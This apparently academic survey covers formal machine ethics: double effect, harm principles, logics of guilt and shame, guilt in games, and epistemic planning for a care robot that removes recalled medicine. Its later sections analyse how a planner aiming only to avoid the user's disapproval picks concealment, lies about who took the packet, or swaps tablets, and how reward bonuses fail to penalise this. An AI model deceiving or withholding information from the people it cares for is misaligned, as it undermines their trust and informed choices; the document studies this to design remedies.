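Many people do care what the agent intended. The *doctrine of double effect*, a principle for acts with both good and bad effects, depends partly on intention. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises it in the *deontic cognitive event calculus*. This calculus belongs to the same family as the system Arkoudas and Bringsjord used for the false-belief task, and has operators for desire, intention and obligation as well as for knowledge and belief. For instance, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t.

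An act complies with the doctrine if:

1. the act is not forbidden;
2. its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount, γ;
3. the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not have been in a situation that required the act.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave clause 5 out of the formal version because it needs difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred. To test clause 4, they remove every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer happens, the bad effect was a means to it.

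The formal version was tested on two cases in which a trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a third person in front of it. Each death has a value of −1, and γ is 0.5. The agent believes it ought to save the two people. From this obligation, the calculus derives an intention to save them, but it does not derive any intention to kill the third person.

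In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program, both acts satisfy the first three clauses, so the verdicts differ only because of clause 4. If we remove the third person, switching the trolley still saves the two, but pushing does not, because there is nobody to push. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing. Its theorem prover took about 1.1 seconds in total to check clauses 1, 3 and 4 for both cases.

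These two cases are among 19 that Hauser and colleagues tested on people, whose choices mostly followed the doctrine. In another of the cases, people accept using harm as a means, which the doctrine forbids. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a *doctrine of triple effect* for such cases, which permits the act as long as the agent does not intend the harm. To predict verdicts, a robot would have to know which doctrine is closer to the judge's view.

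The result of the test for clause 4 also depends on how we describe the harm. Suppose the robot gives Otto's good medicine to a neighbour who needs it more. If the harm is "Otto has lost the packet", we remove both Otto and the packet from the story. The neighbour then gets no medicine, so the harm counts as a means. If the harm is "Otto is ill", we remove only Otto. The neighbour still gets the medicine, so the harm counts as a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition far from perfect but sufficient for a first attempt.

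Intention matters even when two agents do the same thing. In another of their examples, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other car complies with the doctrine. Checking a system therefore requires access to its intentions, which a complete black box does not give. A system can report its intentions in words, but then the check depends on its honesty.

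Otto also cannot observe the care robot's intentions, so he will judge it by those he attributes to it. If he thinks it knew he needed the medicine and took it only to free up shelf space, he may accept that it did not intend to harm him. He would still object under clause 2, because shelf space is not worth his health.

To predict this, the robot would ideally derive a formula such as "the robot believes that Otto believes that its act complies". The 2017 system can't yet do this, because it defines compliance in terms of what the system can prove, which can't be expressed in the language used for agents' beliefs. A robot could probably work around this by running the whole check with Otto's beliefs as its premises, including the intentions he attributes to the robot. The system also can't represent uncertainty.

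### Principles that disagree about a fire

Ignoring intentions does not make principles agree. Limarga and colleagues compare their utilitarian principle with four others, which also judge plans only by the states they lead to:

- **Hedonism** permits a plan if things are better after it than before it.
- **No new harm** rejects a plan that causes a harm which some other plan would not cause.
- **Remove harm** rejects a plan that leaves in place an existing harm which some other plan would remove.
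- **Harm avoidance** combines the last two.

In their example, a fire starts on the top floor of a building full of employees. A robot can evacuate them, put out the fire or call the fire department, in various orders. The employees will be injured if the robot does not evacuate them immediately, and the damage gets worse the longer the fire burns. If injury and damage count as equally serious harms, the harm principles disagree completely:

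| Principle | Plans it permits |
| --- | --- |
| No new harm | Five plans, all starting with the evacuation |
| Remove harm | Five plans, all starting with putting out the fire |
| Harm avoidance | None |

Nobody is hurt at first, so an injury would be a new harm, whereas the fire is an existing one. The robot cannot deal with both immediately, so no plan satisfies harm avoidance. Hedonism also permits no plan, because none would make things better than they were at the start. Utilitarianism permits two plans if people's safety takes priority over the building. In both, the robot evacuates the employees and then puts out the fire, and in one it also calls the fire department.

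Limarga and colleagues prove which of 15 formal properties each principle has. Utilitarianism is the only one of the five principles that always permits at least one of the available plans, so a judge who holds any of the others may disapprove of everything the robot could do. Hedonism is the only one under which the judgement of a plan never depends on the alternatives, so for a judge who holds any other principle, the robot also has to work out which alternatives the judge thinks the robot had.

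All five treat two plans the same way if they lead to the same final state, so none can represent a judge who distinguishes between the two cars that hit the dog. They also leave out the duties that Pagnucco and colleagues rank above outcomes.

### When the judges disagree

Suppose that Otto and Nora both know about the recall, and agree that two things are harmful. One is having unsafe medicine in the cabinet, which is already the case. The other is taking someone's medicine without an explanation, which has not happened yet. Otto judges by "no new harm" and Nora by "remove harm". Applying the definitions gives:

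| Plan | Otto | Nora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the packet | approves | disapproves |
| Remove it without a word | disapproves | approves |
| Explain, then remove it | approves | approves |

The robot should predict each person's verdict separately, because an average of their standards would describe neither person's and could hide the fact that one plan satisfies both. If Otto is asleep and the robot cannot explain first, only the top two plans remain, and someone will disapprove whichever one it chooses. Someone who judges by harm avoidance would disapprove of both. The robot can still predict these verdicts accurately, but it cannot determine from them whose disapproval to accept.

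Even one person may not have a fixed standard. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses evidence that people draw on several moral priorities, including consequences and norms, and consider more of them when they expect to have to justify their answer. Otto might think about privacy only when the cabinet is his own. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reviews evidence that people from different countries judge the same scenario differently, and argues for modelling individual perspectives. For a robot that works with the same few people every day, modelling individuals is probably more useful than a general model of public opinion.

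*Standpoint logic* represents conflicting views in one set of formulas. In *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025), □_s φ means that φ holds from standpoint s, so □_Otto wrong and □_Nora ¬wrong can both be true. Belief operators can do this too, but standpoint logic also lets one standpoint inherit everything that holds from another. If Nora accepts her profession's code, the robot can add the whole code to her standpoint with one statement. *Extending Defeasibility for Propositional Standpoint Logics* (2025) adds rules with exceptions, such as "carers should not take a patient's medicine without asking, except in an emergency".

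Standpoint logic cannot represent the robot being wrong about Otto's standard, or Otto being wrong about the robot's, which is a serious weakness for anticipating blame. This is because the worlds that make up a standpoint are the same whichever world we start from, so □_robot □_Otto φ is true exactly when □_Otto φ is. The logic would have to be used alongside a logic of nested belief.

*NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) combines standpoint logic with a logic of obligation and *subjective logic*, which divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. A robot that knows almost nothing about Otto's view of privacy could use (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), while (0.5, 0.5, 0) would mean that it has plenty of evidence, split equally between the two sides. It has much more reason to ask him in the first case.

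In the main example from Lerma and Peñaloza, an agent divides water among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. It can give the communities 70% and 30%, leaving nothing for the sanctuary, or give them 40% each and the sanctuary 20%. The agent estimates what each party needs to survive and chooses the option with the lowest total *expected free energy*, roughly a measure of how far events are likely to depart from what all the parties expect or prefer. Lerma and Peñaloza suggest that this may favour the second option, but they don't calculate the expected free energy of either.

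The example is worked through only on paper, and agents with conflicting ethical positions are left to future work. The standpoints in the example describe needs, not verdicts. Uncertain data about a community can also lower its priority, and a robot that treated judges the same way would give the least attention to those it understood least.

Other proposals help a machine make a decision despite moral disagreement. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets a planner rank several moral theories, with ties allowed, and applies this to whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) represents stakeholders who hold different ethical theories and uses formal argumentation to reach an agreement between them. It leaves to future work the case where stakeholders model one another, which the robot would need to predict what Otto thinks about its motives. Bringsjord,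 Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, deal with contradictory reports from several agents, where the disagreement is mainly about facts.

The robot cannot learn Otto's values from any of these methods, but it could ask him in advance whether he minds other people opening his cabinet. Unlike a question about the medicine, that question would not reveal the recall or change what he believes about the packet. His answer may still differ from what he feels when he finds the cabinet empty.

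## Guilt, shame and disapproval as beliefs about beliefs

Otto may be angry when he finds the cabinet empty, and a human carer who foresaw his anger might feel guilty or ashamed. *Appraisal theories* in psychology explain such reactions by what a person believes and wants. According to Scherer, an emotion combines a feeling, a bodily response such as a faster heartbeat, an expression, a tendency to act, and an appraisal of the situation. Appraisal theorists hold that the appraisal causes the other four.

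Logicians formalise the appraisal part of an emotion. In *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009) used modal logic to define 20 of the 22 emotions in a theory by Ortony, Clore and Collins. A robot could satisfy such a definition without feeling anything, since it would only need the beliefs and goals that go with the emotion in a person. Guilt and shame matter most for predicting moral judgements, because they connect what an agent thinks of its own conduct with what it believes others think of it.

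### Sharp knives and dull knives

*Coping with shame and sense of guilt* (Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi, 2009) distinguishes guilt from shame by whether the agent believes it could have avoided the bad situation. Maria Miceli, whose work the paper draws on, compares a guilty person to a sharp knife, because guilty people think they have the power to do harm, and an ashamed person to a dull one, because ashamed people think they are inadequate.

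Suppose agent i has just done action a. In slightly simplified notation, the conditions for guilt and shame towards another agent j are:

- guilt: B_i(Sig_j ∧ V_j ∧ did_a ∧ P⟨ā⟩¬V_j)
- shame: B_i(Sig_j ∧ V_j ∧ did_a ∧ P[ā]V_j)

Sig_j means j is one of i's *Significant Others*, the people whose standards i wants to meet. V_j means the present situation is bad by j's standards. P means "just before the latest action, it was true that", and ā means refraining from a. So P⟨ā⟩¬V_j means refraining could have avoided a bad situation, and P[ā]V_j means refraining would have led to one anyway.

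It follows that nobody can feel both guilt and shame towards the same person for the same act. Such an agent would believe that refraining could have avoided the bad situation, and also that it could not have. In the model, every situation has exactly one predecessor, so both beliefs concern the same moment and contradict each other. Axiom D rules this out. (The proof treats the formulas as full definitions, although Turrini and colleagues write them only as sufficient conditions.)

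An agent can still feel guilty towards one person and ashamed towards another. The running example is Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which he first denied. Turrini and colleagues suggest that he felt responsible towards his family for something he had chosen to do, and ashamed towards the American people for lacking the integrity they expected of a president.

### Whose opinion counts

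An agent may or may not have *internalised* a standard, which means letting it guide its own decisions. Turrini and colleagues combine this with whether other people hold the standard:

| Has the agent internalised the standard? | Do others hold it? | If it could have avoided the bad situation | If it could not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | guilt | shame |
| yes | no | guilt towards itself | shame towards itself |
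| no | yes | pride or loneliness | pride or loneliness |
| no | no | indifference | indifference |

If Otto objects to anyone opening his cabinet, but the robot's designers never gave it that standard, the robot belongs in the third row of the table. According to Turrini and colleagues, a person in that row tends towards pride if they have high self-esteem and loneliness if they have low self-esteem. The formulas also count this row as guilt or shame, because they require that j is a Significant Other and that the situation is bad by j's standards, but not that i has internalised the standard.

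Turrini and colleagues describe how agents *cope*, meaning how they change their own beliefs or standards to get rid of the emotion. When an agent with high self-esteem feels guilty, it decides that what it did was not so bad by j's standards, or performs eliminate(j), which removes j from its Significant Others. Conversely, welcome(j) adds j and j's standards. Eliminating one person may not be enough, because others may object to the same thing.

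An agent with low self-esteem copes with guilt by looking for an excuse and comes to believe that it could not have avoided the bad situation. Under the definitions of the two emotions, this belief turns its guilt into shame. It copes with shame by giving up that belief, which turns the shame back into guilt. If the agent followed both rules literally, it would alternate between guilt and shame forever.

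All these operations change only the agent's mind and leave j as upset as before. A care robot that removed Otto from its Significant Others would no longer meet the condition for guilt, but its prediction of his verdict should not change. Turrini and colleagues mention that guilty people want to repair the damage, which would help Otto more, but they leave this out of their rules for coping.

### Ashamed of a tidy room

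In *Shame*, Adam and Longin (2013) reject the condition that an ashamed agent must believe it had no alternative. They argue that Clinton could have refrained from the affair but lacked the moral strength. They also think "I could not have prevented it" is more often something people tell themselves because they are ashamed than a cause of the shame. People can also be ashamed of their hair colour or their origins, for which they are not responsible.

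Their own definition follows an analysis by Castelfranchi and Poggi. Agent i is ashamed before j about a fact φ if:

1. i believes that j believes φ;
2. i believes that j believes that φ shows i to lack some quality p;
3. i believes that the two of them mutually believe that p is an important standard for both;
4. i wants j to believe that i has p.

In the original example, a doctor is ashamed before a patient for not knowing about a new medicine. The doctor only has to think that the patient believes this makes someone a bad doctor, whether or not the doctor agrees, as long as both value being a good doctor and the doctor wants the patient's good opinion.

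Adam and Longin apply this to a boy called Tom, whose friends Maxim and Kenzo have seen his room tidy. Tom believes that they think a tidy room makes him uncool. He wants them to think he is cool, so he is ashamed before them, but not before himself, because he disagrees with their view. His brother Arthur thinks the same as the friends, but Tom doesn't care whether Arthur finds him cool, so condition (4) fails and he feels no shame before Arthur.

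Conditions (1) and (2) are nested beliefs of the kind the care robot already computes, so the definition fits anticipated disapproval better than Turrini and colleagues' does. It may not capture everything people mean by shame, which psychologists still disagree about. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 2018) connects guilt with responsibility and moral self-evaluation, and shame with a sense of inadequacy that need not be moral.

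### Whom to hold responsible

Guilt and disapproval have much in common. In both, someone holds an agent responsible for something bad, and they differ in whether that agent is oneself. Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, analyse guilt, pride, moral approval and moral disapproval in this way, using stit logic. A simplified version of the idea needs only two new symbols. Resp_j φ means that j is responsible for φ, and Bad_i φ means that φ is bad by i's standards:

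- Guilt_i φ = B_i Resp_i φ ∧ Bad_i φ
- Disapproval_i,j φ = B_i Resp_j φ ∧ Bad_i φ

Replacing "bad" with "good" turns guilt into pride and disapproval into approval.

The logic that Lorini, Longin and Mayor use has operators for knowledge at three stages: before an agent chooses, after it has chosen but before it knows what the others chose, and after all the choices are public. Whether someone feels guilty can depend on the stage. Each of the three men who pushed the car off the cliff cannot learn that his own push made no difference until the last stage, when he finds out that the other two pushed.

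For predicting blame, it matters that the simplified definitions use belief. Suppose we replaced B with K, so that Otto disapproves of the robot only if he *knows* that it is responsible:

1. Otto disapproves of the robot for φ, so K_Otto Resp_robot φ is true.
2. By axiom T, whatever Otto knows is true.
3. So Resp_robot φ is true.

Nobody could then disapprove of an innocent robot, which is false. With B, the derivation stops at step 2, because beliefs can be false. The robot can then consistently believe that it is not responsible and that Otto disapproves of it. If Otto also believes that the robot knows what it did and shares his standards, then he believes that it meets the condition for guilt, and he may well expect an apology.

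Lorini and Schwarzentruber point out that full stit logic with groups of agents is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether it is satisfiable. So they use a decidable fragment for emotions such as regret, which depend on what would have happened otherwise.

Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, also gives guilt a size:

guilt = κ × (the best ideality the agent could have achieved − the actual ideality).

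*Ideality* measures how well an outcome satisfies a norm, κ is the agent's sensitivity to the norm, and the calculation holds the other agents' actual choices fixed. Lorini applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a fairness norm that rates an outcome by its lowest payoff. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. With κ = 1, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting is still better against a defector.

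Oddly, someone who cooperates with a defector also feels guilt of 1, because defecting would have raised the lowest payoff from 0 to 1. That lowest payoff was the cooperator's own, so the cooperator in effect feels guilty about being exploited. Agents may still benefit from this kind of guilt, since in repeated games between agents that learned from experience, those more sensitive to the norm earned more in the long run.

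### Letting Cleo down

Lorini's formula doesn't include what anyone else believes. *Psychological game theory* adds this by letting a player's utility depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) uses it to define two kinds of guilt.

Player i *lets down* player j if i's choice leaves j with less money than j expected. Let D be j's expected payoff minus the actual one, or 0 if j got at least as much as expected. The part due to i, written G, is D minus the smallest D that i could have achieved given what everyone else did. Let m be i's own payoff and θ be i's sensitivity to guilt. The two utilities are:

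- simple guilt: u = m − θ × G
- guilt from blame: u = m − θ × (how much j, after seeing the result, thinks i intended to let j down)

With more than two players, i subtracts such a term for each of the others. Under simple guilt, i must estimate what j expected, but under guilt from blame, i must estimate what j will later believe about i's intentions. Those intentions depend on what i thought j expected, so Battigalli and Dufwenberg need beliefs up to the fourth order.

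In their first example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide at the same time whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Cleo sees only that her money has gone. Suppose that θ = 1.5 for both, that everyone expects both to abstain, and that Cleo would suspect them equally. Ann's options are:

| Ann's choice | Money | Utility with simple guilt | Utility with guilt from blame |
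| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steal | 2 | 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1 | 2 − 1.5 × (½ × 2) = 0.5 |

She abstains if she feels simple guilt but steals if she feels guilt from blame, because half of Cleo's suspicion falls on Bob. Splitting the suspicion unequally would not protect Cleo, since at least one of the two suspects would always bear half of it or less and, for θ between 1 and 2, would gain by stealing.

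The two kinds of guilt coincide when there are only two players, they move simultaneously, and chance plays no part. The victim can then work out from the loss alone how much the other player meant to let them down.

Guilt from blame can also discourage kindness. In another example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Ann learns whether a coin toss was bad or good, then chooses "in" or "out". Bob gets $2 if she chooses "out". If she chooses "in", he gets nothing after a bad toss and $8 after a good one. Bob sees only his payoff and expects her to choose "in" every time, for an average of $4.

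After a bad toss, the kind choice is "out", because it gives Bob $2 instead of nothing. But Bob would not know why he got $2. He might conclude that Ann chooses "out" only after a *good* toss, to deprive him of the $8. He would then blame her to degree 2, compared with 1 if she always chose "in". If Ann cares only about avoiding blame, she therefore chooses "in" and leaves him with nothing. This result depends on Bob's uncharitable interpretation, which the theory allows but does not require. The care robot has a similar problem, because Otto will see an empty cabinet and have to guess why it is empty.

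Battigalli and Dufwenberg also assume that everyone knows everyone else's sensitivity to guilt, an assumption they call farfetched. In their equilibria, players hold correct beliefs about one another's beliefs, but Otto does not. A robot could use their utilities without the equilibrium and take Otto's beliefs from a possible-worlds model.

### What people do when others will find out

If people care about blame, they should behave differently depending on what others will find out, even when nobody can retaliate. Battigalli (2008) shows this with a trust game in *Guilt, Shame, and Games with Belief-Dependent Preferences*. Ann can take 1 for herself and leave 1 for Bob, or trust Bob with the decision. Bob can then grab 4 and leave her nothing, or share and keep 2. If he shares, Ann gets either a larger payoff or nothing, depending on luck.

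In Battigalli's simple form of shame, Bob loses θ times Ann's final probability that he grabbed. Suppose θ = 4, luck favours Ann half the time, and she thought beforehand that he would share with probability 2/3. If she ends up with nothing, she will think it equally likely that he grabbed and that he shared but she was unlucky.

| What Ann learns | Bob's utility if he grabs | Bob's utility if he shares |
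| --- | --- | --- |
| What Bob did | 4 − 4 × 1 = 0 | 2 − 4 × 0 = 2 |
| Only her own payoff | 4 − 4 × ½ = 2 | 2 − 4 × ¼ = 1 |

Bob shares if Ann will find out what he did, and grabs if she will not. Simple guilt does not predict this difference, because it depends only on what Ann expected and what she gets.

Experiments support both motives. Battigalli cites a 2006 study by Charness and Dufwenberg in which players in Bob's position shared more often when they believed that Ann expected them to. Free-form messages before the game raised both the expectations and the sharing. Attanasi and Nagel found the same effect when they told both players how sensitive to guilt Bob was. These results fit simple guilt, but neither experiment varied what Ann learned afterwards. When Tadelis (2007) varied this, behaviour changed in the direction the table predicts.

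Tadelis's result is the best evidence here that people care about blame itself as well as about letting others down, but it does not show which kind of blame they care about. Bob might dislike Ann thinking that he grabbed, that he meant to disappoint her, or that he is a greedy person, and any of the three would lead him to grab more often when she sees only her payoff. Battigalli leaves experiments that could distinguish these motives to future work.

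### Accused of something it did not do

Suppose that Nora took the packet while Otto was asleep, and Otto thinks the robot did it. The robot knows that it is innocent and could not have stopped her. It counts Otto among its Significant Others, shares his view that carers should be trustworthy, and wants him to think that it is. Applying each definition to this case and to the original story gives:

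| Definition | Nora took the packet | The robot took it, knowing it was unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt (Turrini and colleagues) | no | yes |
| Guilt (own responsibility and own standards) | no | no |
| Simple guilt | no | no |
| Shame before Otto (Adam and Longin) | yes | yes |
| Guilt from blame | yes | yes |

The last two rows depend on what Otto believes, so an innocent agent can still be blamed. In Cleo's game, if Ann steals and Bob does not, Cleo still blames each of them to degree 1, and Bob loses 1.5 although he took nothing. If he had expected Ann to steal, he could have taken a share without being blamed any more for it. Simple guilt would not have stopped him either, since Cleo was going to lose her money anyway.

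The "yes" in the first row is more surprising. It follows because people in Turrini and colleagues' model are never wrong about what is bad by their own standards. If Otto believes that the present situation is bad, then V_Otto is true, even if he believes it only because he is wrong about the medicine. The robot acted and could have left the packet alone, so it meets the condition for guilt even though it knows that it protected him.

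Some philosophers might accept part of this result. On the usual account, guilt includes the thought that one has done something morally wrong. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* argues against this, using a case much like Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who hits a child who has run into the road. Williams calls the driver's reaction "agent-regret", and the paper counts it as a kind of guilt. But the driver actually harmed someone, whereas the harm to Otto exists only in his beliefs. It seems better to say that the robot should expect disapproval, and to keep "guilt" for cases where the agent itself thinks something bad has happened.

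Adam and Longin's logic cannot represent how Nora could clear the robot's name by telling Otto that she took the packet. The logic treats news as an announcement that only deletes worlds, so if the robot took the packet in every world that Otto considers possible, this remains true whatever Nora tells him. The other three conditions for shame continue to hold for the same reason. Shame about a plain fact, once present, persists after every announcement, by a theorem that Adam and Longin state for formulas of this kind. Plausibility rankings would help here, as they did when Otto heard about the recall.

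Adam and Longin want to extend their logic with *shame aversion*. An agent that expects to be ashamed would adopt the goal of making one of the four conditions false. For example, Tom could tidy an untidy room before his girlfriend Lila arrives, in case she thinks mess is immature. An agent could also prevent others from learning the facts. An innocent robot would have no reason to do this, because the facts would show its innocence. But a robot that took good medicine to free up shelf space could avoid shame by keeping Otto from finding out.

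## Planning with what observers will believe

A robot that can predict Otto's disapproval can also look for a way to avoid it. This is a planning problem, in which the robot searches for actions that lead from the present situation to its goal. Ordinary planners describe both using physical facts, such as where the packet is. In *epistemic planning*, the goal can also include what people know or believe.

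Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, defines an epistemic planning task by three components:

- an initial possible-worlds model;
- a finite set of actions, each of which specifies what it changes and who can tell that it has happened;
- a goal formula, which may contain knowledge operators for any of the agents.

A solution is a sequence of actions that the planner can perform one after another and that makes the goal true in the final model. To find one, the planner applies the product update for each action it considers.

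Bolander's running example is a father who has to collect his daughter's birthday present from the post office and wrap it without her finding out. His goal is "I am at home, I have the present, it is wrapped, and ¬K_Daughter (I have the present)". Only people in the same place as the father see him wrap the present, so if his daughter is at home, he has to wrap it at the post office. Without the last part of the goal, the planner would count wrapping it in front of her as a success.

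The father may not know which of two post offices has the present. A fixed sequence of six actions takes him to both, even if he finds the present at the first. Bolander also considers *policies*, in which each action depends on the situation, so the father can finish in four steps if the present is at the first post office. A policy must assign the same action to any two situations that the planner cannot tell apart. A care robot would need a policy too, since it can't be sure in advance whether Otto will be awake.

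No program can solve every epistemic planning task, but many simple tasks can be reduced to ordinary planning. In one task from the benchmark *EnactToM* (2026), a bowl must be on a table, a cabinet must be open, and agent 0 must know that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. The software replaces the nested knowledge condition with a single ordinary fact and adds actions such as observing the bowl. A standard planner can then search for a plan.

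Otto's verdict also depends on his values, which a goal about beliefs leaves out. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes two extensions. *Empathetic planning* considers another agent's preferences, and *cognitive planning* aims to influence another agent's state of mind more generally. In the example below, Otto's values stay fixed, so a goal about his beliefs is enough.

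### Two ways to avoid Otto's disapproval

Let "Otto disapproves" mean that he believes all four conditions of the schema hold. The robot's goal is "the packet is gone and Otto does not disapprove". Without the first half, the robot could succeed by doing nothing.

At the start, the packet is in the cabinet and the medicine is unsafe (w2), but Otto considers only w4 possible, where the medicine is safe. The robot can remove the packet, wait for Otto to leave the room, or tell him about the recall and the notice it has read. We assume that Otto believes what the robot tells him, and that a plausibility ranking lets him give up his old belief.

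If the robot removes the packet in front of Otto without saying anything, all four conditions hold and the plan fails. But two other plans reach the goal. In one, the robot waits for Otto to leave before removing the packet, so condition (1) does not hold. In the other, the robot explains the recall and then removes the packet while Otto watches. Otto's link leads from w1 back to w1, so he believes that the robot took the packet but also that it knew the medicine was unsafe. Condition (2) therefore does not hold. Condition (4) does not hold either, because the robot gave its reasons first.

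Both plans take two actions and make the goal true, so the planner does not favour the honest one. If Otto is already out, concealment takes only one action, and a planner that searches for the shortest plan will choose it. The planner is working correctly, because "Otto does not disapprove" is true whenever any of the four conditions is missing from his beliefs, whether he is well informed or has no idea what happened.

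The planner also checks the goal only in the final model. Otto may discover the concealment when he opens the cabinet, so the designers could end every plan with him opening it. This would discourage the simplest kind of concealment, but the robot could still swap the tablets for harmless ones that look the same.

A better remedy is to add goals about whether Otto's beliefs are true. The table shows four plans that would not lead Otto to disapprove, and what he would correctly believe under each.

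| Plan | The medicine is unsafe | The packet is gone | The robot took it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the packet while Otto is out | no | no | no |
| Tell him about the recall, then remove the packet while he is out | yes | no | no |
| Do the same, then tell him that Nora took it | yes | yes | no |
| Explain, then remove the packet in front of him | yes | yes | yes |

The goal "Otto's beliefs about the medicine are true" rules out only the first plan. If the robot also needs Otto to know that the packet is gone, it can still lie about who took it. To leave explanation as the only option, the goal must cover what the robot itself did.

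It also matters whether such a goal only forbids false beliefs or requires true ones. Suppose Otto suspects that the robot sometimes tidies his cabinet while he is out. If it secretly removes the packet, he will be unsure whether the packet is still there, as Nora was. The first kind of goal would allow this, because Otto has no false belief about the packet, but the second would not.

Designers could instead rank the ways of influencing beliefs. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes Sakama's proposed order of preference: telling the truth, then withholding information, then bullshit (roughly, saying something without believing it either true or false), and finally lying. With this order, the robot would explain the recall whenever that was enough, but would resort to concealment if Otto refused to believe the explanation. With the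 added goals, it would have no plan in that case and would have to either leave the packet where it was or accept his disapproval.

### Side effects on beliefs

Robots can also leave people with false beliefs when their goals have nothing to do with beliefs. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, give that name to changes in people's knowledge or beliefs that a system's objective does not mention. A comparable physical side effect is a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room because nobody told it not to. In one of the paper's everyday examples, someone secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, and a housemate still expects to have it after dinner.

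By this definition, Otto's false belief that his packet is still in the cabinet is a side effect of the concealment plan, because the goal concerns only his disapproval. This is so even though the plan depends on this belief to work.

A system can cause false beliefs by what it tells people, by actions they misinterpret, or by changing something while they are not looking. It can also cause ignorance, for instance by putting things where nobody will find them. Even a true belief can do harm. For example, Bob thinks that the mall is closed but would be safe to visit if it were open. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that it is open, so he goes there during a pandemic and gets infected.

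McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because they are harder to predict and detect. We can't inspect someone's beliefs the way we can see a broken vase and react to it.

To avoid some of these effects, Klassen and colleagues adapt a method from reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The robot acts first, and then a human acts with a reward function of her own. When the robot finishes, it receives a bonus:

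bonus = α × E[V(h, s)].

Here s is the actual state of the world, h is what the human has observed so far, and V(h, s) is the total reward she can expect from then on. V depends on both because h determines what she will do and s determines what will happen when she does it. E is the average over the tasks she might have, since the robot does not know which one she has. The weight α determines how much her reward counts in the robot's planning compared with its own.

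### Five scenes in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. The robot needs utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right to cook a meal. A human then comes in who didn't see what the robot did and can't see into closed cupboards. Each action reduces the reward of whoever performs it by 1 unit.

They compared their robot with one that ignores the human and one that takes her reward into account but assumes she can see everything. The table shows how much reward the human loses because of the robot's actions.

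| What happens | Robot that models what she can see | Robot that ignores her | Robot that assumes she sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She wants the dishes and will search both cupboards | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| She wants the utensils and will search both cupboards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| She wants the dishes but will search only one cupboard | 0 | she never finishes | 0 |
| The floor is wet | 0 | 10 | 10 |
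| A cupboard contains expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the first three scenes, the robot that ignores the human leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes she sees everything uses the cupboard on the right, which would be more convenient for somebody who knew where things were. Only the robot that models what she can see puts both items back where she expects them, which takes 4 units.

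In the fourth scene, the robot's shortest route runs straight over a "Wet Floor" sign. Taking that route knocks the sign down, and the human later slips because she has no other way to tell that the floor is wet. A robot that models what she can see takes a detour, which costs 2 units. A robot that assumes she sees everything knocks the sign down, because she would not need it to know that the floor is wet.

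The fifth scene concerns a true belief. If the robot leaves the cupboard open, the human sees the food but not that it has expired, so she eats it and gets sick. Only the robot that models what she can see takes the extra step of closing the door.

These results depend on α, which Klassen and colleagues set to 4.01. The robot considers it equally likely that the human wants the dishes or the utensils, so leaving everything in the corner costs her 3.5 units on average. With α = 1, the robot would not put things back, because doing so takes 4 units and saves her only 3.5. It would still walk around the sign, because 2 is less than 10.

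The experiments demonstrate the idea under fairly generous assumptions. The robot could see everything, there was only one human, and the researchers wrote her possible ways of behaving by hand. In a real home, the robot would have to learn how people behave. The first version of the paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), suggests that the robot could sample rewards the human might have and simulate what she would do to earn them.

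A more basic limitation is that a false belief counts against the robot only if it lowers the human's reward. Suppose Otto's reward is his health. If the robot secretly removes the unsafe medicine, he will be healthier, so the robot gets a larger bonus and has no reason to tell him. The expired-food scene is already a bit like this. The robot keeps the human safe by closing the door, and she leaves without finding out about the expired food in her kitchen.

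The robot can also earn a bonus for making the human better off than she was at the start. If designers want the robot only to avoid harm, they can cap the bonus at her expected reward in the initial state. With the cap, the robot would no longer earn anything extra by removing the unsafe medicine, but it would still lose nothing through concealment.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly penalize causing false beliefs and has trouble with tasks whose aim is to find something out. They propose representing people's beliefs explicitly, as epistemic logic does. They also note that people sometimes consider it acceptable to cause a false belief, as when parents tell children about the tooth fairy.

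The 2022 version adds a warning about systems that try to guide people's mental states. A news app, for instance, might censor bad news to avoid upsetting its readers. A care robot whose only goal is to avoid Otto's disapproval would have a similar reason to withhold information from him.

### Preferences for true beliefs

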